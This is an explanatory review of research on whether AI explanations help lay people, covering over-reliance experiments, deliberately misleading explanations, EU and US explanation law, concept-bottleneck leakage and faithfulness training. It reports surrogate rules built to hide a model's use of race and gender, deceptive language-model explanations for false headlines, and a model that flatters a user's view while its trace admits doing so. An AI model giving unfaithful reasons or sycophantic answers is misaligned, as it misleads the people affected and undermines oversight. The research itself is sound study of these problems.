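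When Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation, but it would explain how agreement could rise while accuracy stayed the same. Suppose the AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and people follow 56 of its right predictions and 18 of its wrong ones. They also get 12 cases right by rejecting wrong predictions, for a total of 68 correct decisions. If an explanation leads them to follow two more right predictions and two more wrong ones, they still make 68 correct decisions but accept 20 wrong answers instead of 18.

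This experiment therefore conflicts less with the others than it seems to. It mainly found that the *degree* of persuasiveness made little difference, and that plain explanations were enough to increase agreement. The stories that Martens and colleagues tested did not increase agreement, perhaps because the researchers compared them with SHAP charts, which are also explanations.

### Why the results differ

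Much of the disagreement arises because studies make different comparisons. Xu and colleagues report a loss of 21.1 points compared with people's unaided judgement, but only 6.5 of those points are due to the written reasons. The studies by Palod and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues had no group without AI, so their figures measure only the effect of adding an explanation to an AI answer. These effects range from slightly negative to a few points, in line with the 6.5 points in Xu and colleagues' study of moles. Quoting the 21 points as the effect of explanations makes them look about three times as harmful as they were.

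The cases also differ in whether people can check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, and that they are useful mainly when they let the person verify the answer. The MIT Solve experiment supports this, since adding a rationale made people more likely to follow the AI on matters of opinion but not on criteria they could check against facts. Lay people looking at moles had more trouble checking the answer, because they could see the border that GPT-4V mentioned but didn't know how uneven a harmless border can be.

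Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment could not verify a stranger's income, but they got immediate feedback, so a few wrong predictions with confident explanations gave them a reason to discount the next one. A patient may wait weeks to learn that a chatbot was wrong about a mole, and a borrower may never learn that a refusal was a mistake.

Even without feedback or expertise, people can benefit from explanations if those for wrong answers tend to look different from those for right ones. Suppose an AI is right half the time and its explanations sound convincing for 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. An answer with a convincing explanation then still has a 50% chance of being right. If only 40% of the explanations for wrong answers sound convincing, the chance rises to 80/(80 + 40), or 67%, and a person who accepts only answers with convincing explanations will do better.

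The figures in Palod and colleagues' paper imply that 45% of the reasoning traces that people found helpful came with a wrong answer, compared with 56% of those they found unhelpful. For one-sided arguments, the figures are 49% and 53%. Finding a trace unhelpful was therefore a weak sign that its answer was wrong, perhaps because a model that is about to give a wrong answer sometimes writes a confused trace. Finding a one-sided argument unhelpful was almost no sign of a wrong answer, which makes sense because the researchers had told a language model to defend each answer whether it was right or wrong. These comparisons are rough because the numbers behind the percentages are small, and some people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

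Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment with a similar result. Kim and colleagues found that when people answered general knowledge questions, a language model's explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested explanations designed to differ between good and bad answers. They showed people pairs of chatbot answers, one better supported than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then added truthful notes, such as a warning that a poor answer had "no traceable origin", and asked again. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 cases without notes and 165 of 300 with them. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the judgements. Participants may also have changed their choice because the researchers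 repeated the question right after giving them a hint. These notes described how well each answer was supported, whereas GPT-4V gave reasons in favour of whatever the classifier had predicted.

Explanations may mislead people by stopping them from checking, but this is less certain. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. When explanations were shown, participants looked more at them and less at the plan, which suggests that reading replaced some of the checking. Yet participants accepted about as many suggestions as without them and were no more confident. Less checking may lead to over-reliance only when the explanation is wrong and a closer look would have shown it.

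## Can explanations mislead by design, and does the law forbid it?

An explanation can mislead people even when everyone involved is honest, as when GPT-4V justified a classifier's mistakes about moles. People can also design explanations to mislead. European data protection law and US credit law both require true reasons for many automated decisions, but the people who receive those reasons can rarely check them.

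### Who gains from a misleading explanation?

Suppose the law forbids the lender from the earlier example to use postcodes, because they reveal too much about applicants' race. If the lender uses them anyway, it has a strong motive to write "your income is too low", because giving the true reason would admit guilt. A company that sells AI systems has a milder motive, because hospitals and banks are probably more willing to buy a model whose reasons sound sensible, whether or not the model used them. Someone who spreads false stories wants readers to accept a claim, and a language model can supply reasons for it in seconds.

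The lender has to hide how its model works, so its explanation must be unfaithful. Someone who spreads a false story may have no model to hide, only a claim and text to support it.

### Rules that leave out race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether an explanation could hide a model's use of race and gender. The model predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The participants were law students who knew at least a little about bail decisions, so they were not a lay audience.

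First, 47 students looked at 37 facts about defendants and marked the ones a model should and shouldn't use. They most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the other two facts. The model was itself a list of readable rules, so they could show it to some students and find out what people thought of it when they knew the truth. Other students saw one of three surrogates fitted to imitate the model. The question was whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

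| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail record and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail record and missed court dates only, out of the four | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part in this step, about ten per group, so the percentages are rough. But the difference between the groups that saw race and gender in the rules and those that didn't is large enough that it's unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving out race and gender was enough to win over most students, even without adding the facts they wanted to see. A warning that the rules showed only correlations, not causes, didn't prevent this.

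The surrogates could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant partly reveal race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even when it agrees with the model in every case. If two facts always have the same value, the model can use the forbidden one while the explanation names the permitted one. A regulator who checked only the rate of agreement would miss this, but changing one fact at a time would expose the difference, as with the lender's income rule.

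Six more students could ask for rules showing how the model treated different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. The group is very small, but the result suggests that the deception depends on who chooses what the explanation covers.

Other kinds of explanation may be open to abuse too, since research that Lakkaraju and Bastani cite found that small changes to an input can change its explanation drastically.

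### False reasons for believing a headline

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations that support false claims. In the main part of their experiment, 589 people in the US rated true and false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could change their rating. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. The verdict was sometimes deliberately wrong.

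The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is false because" for both true and false headlines. They kept the explanations that fitted the headlines best. None of the explanations, honest or deceptive, described how an AI had reached its verdict, so the experiment is about persuasion, not faithfulness.

A wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. The label produced about 70% of the combined effect in both cases, close to its share in the experiment on moles.

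Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler explanation is that people who already lean toward the correct answer have less room to move when the AI agrees with them. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up by only one point but down by three, so the result doesn't show that lies are better arguments.

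Some of the deceptive explanations were *logically invalid*, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if the reason were true. "This is true because many newspapers cover the subject" would be an example. For false headlines, invalid explanations persuaded people less than valid ones did, by an estimated 0.35 points (p = 0.02). The difference was not significant for true headlines that the AI called false.

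The researchers conclude that teaching people logic could help protect them from deceptive explanations. It would probably help against invalid arguments, but a valid argument can start from an invented fact, and readers will notice only if they know the facts or look them up. People who scored higher on a short test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation, but they rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, which may have made them feel well informed.

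### Equal trust in right and wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave each of 205 people 40 exam-style questions, along with an AI's answer to each question and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers had a language model write the explanations in various styles, then removed the least convincing ones. For each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based the rating on.

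In about 65% of cases, people said they relied on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not significant. When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-tie applies only to cases where people gave the explanation as their reason. Across all cases, they trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. Participants also chose their reason after seeing the answer. Someone who spotted a mistake would naturally cite their own knowledge, which removes many of the detected errors from the cases attributed to explanations. Nobody saw answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations created.

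People trusted wrong answers about biology, medicine and health more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76), but they trusted wrong answers about mathematics and logic much less than right ones (3.95 against 4.98). A reader can sometimes find the faulty step in a calculation, but most people can't check a medical fact without looking it up. The styles that worked best resembled expert writing, often with a neutral tone and citations or formulas. Flattery and emotional language generally did worse.

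Fan and colleagues name three groups as most vulnerable: people with less formal education, younger people, and people who already trusted AI. The figures below show how well some groups distinguished right answers from wrong ones:

| Group | Extra trust in right answers (points out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Less formal education or some college | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.56 |
| Master's degree | 0.59 |
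| Aged 18 to 24 | 0.14 |
| Aged 65 or over | 1.07 |
| Strong trust in AI beforehand | 1.17 |

The figures support the claim about education and age, although the oldest group was small and the gap for the youngest was not quite significant. People with strong prior trust in AI distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any other group in the table. The researchers call them vulnerable because they trusted everything more, including the wrong answers, which they rated 4.61 on average. They would probably accept many wrong answers in practice, even though they could see a difference.

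### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

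A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet gave her a poor rating. When she asked for the reasons, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. It added that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was "contrary to the facts". It warned that the right to information would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information.

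The EU Court held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must therefore be both true of the model and clear to the reader. A company can't satisfy the law by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. By this standard, a letter that attributed a decision to the applicant's income when it was actually based on her postcode would break the law, however easy it was to read.

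The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual statement can be true and still leave out most of the reasons, as in the lender example with a fifth income band. But the company must also explain which of the applicant's data it used and how, so a letter that mentioned only income would probably not be enough.

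If a company objects that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. An outsider can then compare the explanation with the model, but usually only after someone complains. The Austrian customer had reason to complain because her good score contradicted the refusal, whereas a borrower who receives a false but consistent letter has no such clue. The process is also slow. The EU Court decided what the customer was entitled to know more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019.

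### The EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply even if an employee makes the final decision. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

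The article explicitly requires clarity, but it has no equivalent of "actually applied". A court could well decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful, as the Vienna court's reasoning about the GDPR suggests. Even then, an account of the system's *role* could be true but not very informative. For example, "The system rated you as high risk, and our employee followed the rating" describes the role accurately but doesn't explain the rating.

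It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, delayed several important duties. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. For systems on the high-risk list, including those for credit assessment, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

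Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay to Chapter III doesn't directly postpone it. On a literal reading, it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define which systems count as high-risk are in the delayed part, so a lender could argue that it legally has no high-risk system until December 2027. Whether a court would agree is uncertain.

### Refusal letters in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must name the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but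 it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

They still leave some choice about which true reasons to give. The commentary accepts more than one way to pick the main reasons from a credit score. For each factor, a lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. For the refused applicant in band 2, who lives outside the favoured postcodes, the two methods give different letters:

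| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for postcode | Where the applicant falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2.5 | 2 | Income by 0.5, postcode by 2 |
| Applicants who just passed, with 5 points | 1 | 4 | Postcode by 4 |

The top row uses the same averages as the earlier SHAP example. A letter based on that row could list income as a second reason. That would be accurate, because the lender did score her income, but no change of income band would have got her the loan. The applicants who just passed all had lower incomes than she did, so a letter based on them would list only the postcode.

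A lender that uses a forbidden factor can't write an honest letter without admitting to discrimination. The duty to give true reasons therefore puts the most pressure on lenders that discriminate, but its effect on them depends on whether an investigator compares their letters with their models.

### What developers do with an explanation policy

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well developers explain AI systems when they have a written policy to follow. The 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, many with work experience. As coursework, they explained an AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, writing one explanation of the system in general and one of a single diagnosis.

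In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of the policy. Some versions were a single sentence, others had a detailed list of requirements, and some gave a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. The students' grades didn't depend on following the policy, and they often ignored it. The length and purpose of the policy made little difference. Many students claimed to have complied when they obviously had not.

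In the second experiment, the grades of 70 other students did depend on the policy. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 20% properly reported which personal data the system used, and 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm. The policy required language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. Across both experiments, only four explanations of a diagnosis met that standard, and no student met it in both explanations.

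Enforcement had even less effect on quality. The researchers judged that 87.7% of the explanations for patients required knowledge of machine learning in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second. Almost all the students marked areas on the photograph, mostly with standard tools such as anchors and LIME, but they often didn't say what the marks meant. One student printed the attribution scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Enforcement did lead more students to mention practical matters, such as a patient's next steps or how good the photographs need to be.

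The two experiments took place in different semesters, and students were told whom to write for only in the second, so enforcement may not explain every difference. The students had no access to patients or nurses, and the researchers rated the explanations themselves instead of testing them on such readers. Professional teams might do better, though Nahar and colleagues point out that few have anyone trained to write explanations for the public.

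The policy called for clear, timely and accessible explanations, but it didn't call on developers to test whether they matched the model. The researchers' example of a good explanation for patients names the disease, describes it as abnormal blood vessels in the retina, warns of blindness and urges the patient to see a specialist. A patient would probably find this more useful than a heat map, but it doesn't explain why the system made the diagnosis.

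## What helps lay people get explanations that are both faithful and useful?

Researchers disagree about whether a useful explanation is good enough if it doesn't describe how the model decided.

### Should an explanation try to convince?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations of AI decisions shouldn't aim to be plausible. People explain things for purposes such as learning, teaching, assigning blame and justifying themselves, but the person receiving an explanation doesn't share that last purpose. A borrower wants to understand the lender's decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue", especially when the model is wrong, because a persuasive explanation then turns an innocent mistake into something like a lie. They want readers to learn what the model did before judging for themselves whether it makes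 sense.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, put more weight on context. They say that most explanations describe how the algorithm reached its decision, while people who have to act on a recommendation need to know why it makes sense. They call systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense *Explanatory AI*. A loan officer, for example, could keep the attribution scores for the auditors and give the applicant a plain-language story.

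In interviews with six AI experts and six nursing staff in German home care, the nursing staff wanted plain language, videos and concrete examples, and never asked how an algorithm works. But they were talking about tools for their own work, and a borrower who has just been denied a loan has more reason to ask how the algorithm works.

Meske and colleagues allow an explanation to leave out detail, but they say that giving reasons the model's decision doesn't support is "never acceptable". Telling a refused loan applicant "your income is too low" would therefore be unacceptable if the decision didn't rest on her income. The limit is looser for software that explains a subject in general instead of a particular decision, since its text only has to match its sources. The statement "Lenders often refuse people with low incomes" would be allowed, and the applicant would probably take it as the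 reason for her own refusal.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They add that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". An applicant who acted on the income letter by earning more would still not get the loan. An applicant who received the postcode letter could move house, try another lender or, if the law forbids the use of postcodes, complain. A test of actionability should count complaining as an action, even though it changes nothing about the applicant.

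Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest treating a language model's explanations as arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh. That could suit a doctor choosing between diagnoses, but it does little to help the borrower, because someone else makes the decision.

All three positions therefore reject the income letter. They differ mainly on how much true detail to leave out and whether to adjust the rest to sound convincing.

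### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of relying on explanations of models they can't. If the model is a short formula or a list of rules, publishing it gives a faithful explanation by definition. But people may still not understand it, as the lender's one-line formula showed.

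Readable designs can also reduce accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg tested three systems that highlight words in a text and then decide from those words alone. Compared with similar networks that read the whole text, the systems made 0% to 199% more errors, depending on the system and the task. One system made 22% more errors on film reviews, so if the full-text network made 10 errors in 100 reviews, this system would make about 12.

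Highlighted words can also hide the real reason for a decision. In one invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The component that selects words has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, so it classifies the review as negative. But it passes only the word "disappointed" to the component that makes the decision, which then also classifies the review as negative. Because the reader never sees that "Iran" influenced the result, the prejudice looks like a harmless mistake.

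Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first decides from the full text, a second component highlights some words, and the system checks that those words alone produce the same decision. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it guarantees only that the highlighted words support the decision. Suppose the lender checked its letters this way and counted empty boxes as zero. A form showing only the applicant's income would score 2 and be refused, so "your income" would pass the check, but a completely blank form would be refused too. Jacovi and Goldberg also want explanations to show why the model chose one answer *rather than another*. That would help here, since no income band would have got her the loan.

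### Concepts that carry hidden information

Nobody can write a readable rule about 150,000 pixel values. A *concept bottleneck model* gets round this by deciding in two steps, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is a list of predicted concepts, and ŷ is the decision. For a photograph of a mole, the concepts might be "uneven border" and "several colours". Because the second step receives only the concepts, a reader can see its entire input, correct a mistaken concept and check whether the decision changes.

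Somebody has to choose the concepts and label them in the training data, and their choice limits how accurate the model can be, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. Some designers add a route around the concepts to recover the lost accuracy. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), this route lets other information reach the decision directly.

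Even without a bypass, the concepts can carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a lender's model has the concept "steady job" but no concept for postcodes. The first step could learn to output 0.91 for people with steady jobs in favoured postcodes and 0.92 for people with steady jobs elsewhere. The second step could then approve applicants who score 0.91 and refuse those who score 0.92. Anyone reading the concepts would see "steady job" for both groups, even though the decision depended on postcode.

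Rounding both numbers to "yes" would stop this leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that yes-or-no concepts leak less, but still leak. Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly harm the model's performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) observes. One test is to keep only concepts that should be irrelevant to the decision, such as "owns a dog" for a loan. If the model can still predict the decision from them, they must be carrying other information.

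The amount of leakage depends on the design. In a test with shuffled concepts, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of leakage in its own design but reported that an older one "leaks strongly". A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts contained than the true concepts did. The ordinary design scored 0.052 and two others scored about 0.1. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts.

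### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can also train a language model to give more faithful explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on constructed examples of faithful explanations, and faithfulness rose in most settings. Training on the correct answers alone made little difference or lowered faithfulness, so the benefit came from the explanations.

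Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used planted cues such as a professor's opinion. A second language model reads the reasoning trace and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence correctly, and training then favours the rewritten version. The score combines two abilities:

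Score = √(share of influenced answers detected × (1 − false alarm rate))

A reader who detects 49% of the influenced answers and raises no false alarms scores 70%. For one large model, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, detection rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%.

For example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and says she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answers "no" without mentioning her opinion as a reason. After training, it argues in its trace that eating the donut was wrong, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answers "no". The answer is as flattering as before, so the training helps only users who read the trace, because they can now discount the answer.

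The improvement was much smaller with more general changes to the questions. Predictions improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four sets this was because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training also barely helped with cues *against* an answer, such as a hidden note marking it as incorrect (from 53% to 57%). The model's own accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

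Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or opinion if, and only if, it had changed the answer. For example, a model might be told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answer that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

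Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For inserted opinions, it rose from near zero to 0.664 in the better case. If the errors were evenly split, about 83 explanations in 100 would be correct, compared with 50 if the explanations always mentioned the insertion. But training on inserted words carried over only weakly to opinions in one model (a correlation of 0.178) and not in the other. The explanations also got shorter. The researchers determined which insertions were influential before training and didn't recheck as the models changed, so some of the gain may come from changes in the answers. They didn't test the explanations on people.

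In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of ordinary mistakes instead of planting cues. In one case, the names "max" and "min" misled a model about the range of a function called randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

They used thousands of such experiments to train models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given change would alter their behaviour. The models became much better at this, including on kinds of conversation and planted cues that weren't in the training. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker language models predict the results, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Such explanations could mislead lay readers too, since people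 tend to find confident detail convincing.

Verbalizers didn't help either. When Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model access to activation oracles or Natural Language Autoencoders, it predicted the effects of changes no better than from the conversation alone. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that the cause led to the behaviour in only 0.6% of the relevant cases.

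Researchers also disagree about whether a model has an advantage over other models in explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained their own calculations more accurately than other models did. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained one model to predict another's behaviour. A lender doesn't need to settle this to explain a single decision, because it can change the postcode on the application, run the model again and report the result. This is more reliable than asking the model what would happen.

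### Making people think first

The remaining remedies are meant to help people judge whether the AI's answer is right, but they don't make an explanation more faithful. *Cognitive forcing functions* discourage people from accepting the answer too quickly, for example by making them wait for the AI's suggestion so that they form their own view first.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested several of these designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. The table shows how often people picked the right one. The first row is a rough calculation from the other two:

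| | No AI | AI with plain explanations | AI with forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed, because people apparently also rejected more correct suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes the result the same way. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Such designs make most sense where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

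People found the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations, and they tended to trust and like the AI more in conditions where they caught fewer of its errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective designs frustrating, so a company that chose by customer satisfaction would probably drop those designs. Forcing may also help some people more than others. When participants had to choose the best replacement too, it significantly improved their handling of wrong suggestions only if they enjoyed effortful thinking.

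Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that making people answer first is better than making them wait. In the mole experiment, the order of the two judgements didn't affect final accuracy.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. They doubt that people accept wrong answers because of a fixed mental habit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, if an AI estimates a meal's calories by listing the calories in each ingredient, a person has to judge every ingredient to check the total.

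In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations didn't reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, because checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand or people were paid more for correct answers. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer.

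A maze is an ideal case for checking an explanation, because anyone can see whether a route reaches the exit. A borrower can check from her payslip that the lender recorded her income correctly, but not whether her income decided the outcome. She could check that if the lender let her change the postcode or income in an online form and see the model's new decision. Such a form would be both faithful and easy to check if it ran the real model, but these experiments didn't test one.

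### Sources and contradictions

For chatbot answers, the cheapest check is often a link. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, along with answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both. The explanations argued that the answer was correct and didn't describe how a model had reached it. The first two columns show how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

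| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than a bare answer did, but fewer of both than an explanation did. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level for a bare answer.

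The best choice therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the percentages stayed the same, sources alone would give the best accuracy when the chatbot is right up to about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation would be best above that. An explanation without sources would never be best. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the figures may differ for easier ones.

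Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources in the experiment were also real and relevant, which isn't true of every chatbot's sources.

Contradictions in explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies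 to users. Training the chatbot to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate would remove one of the few warning signs that lay people noticed.
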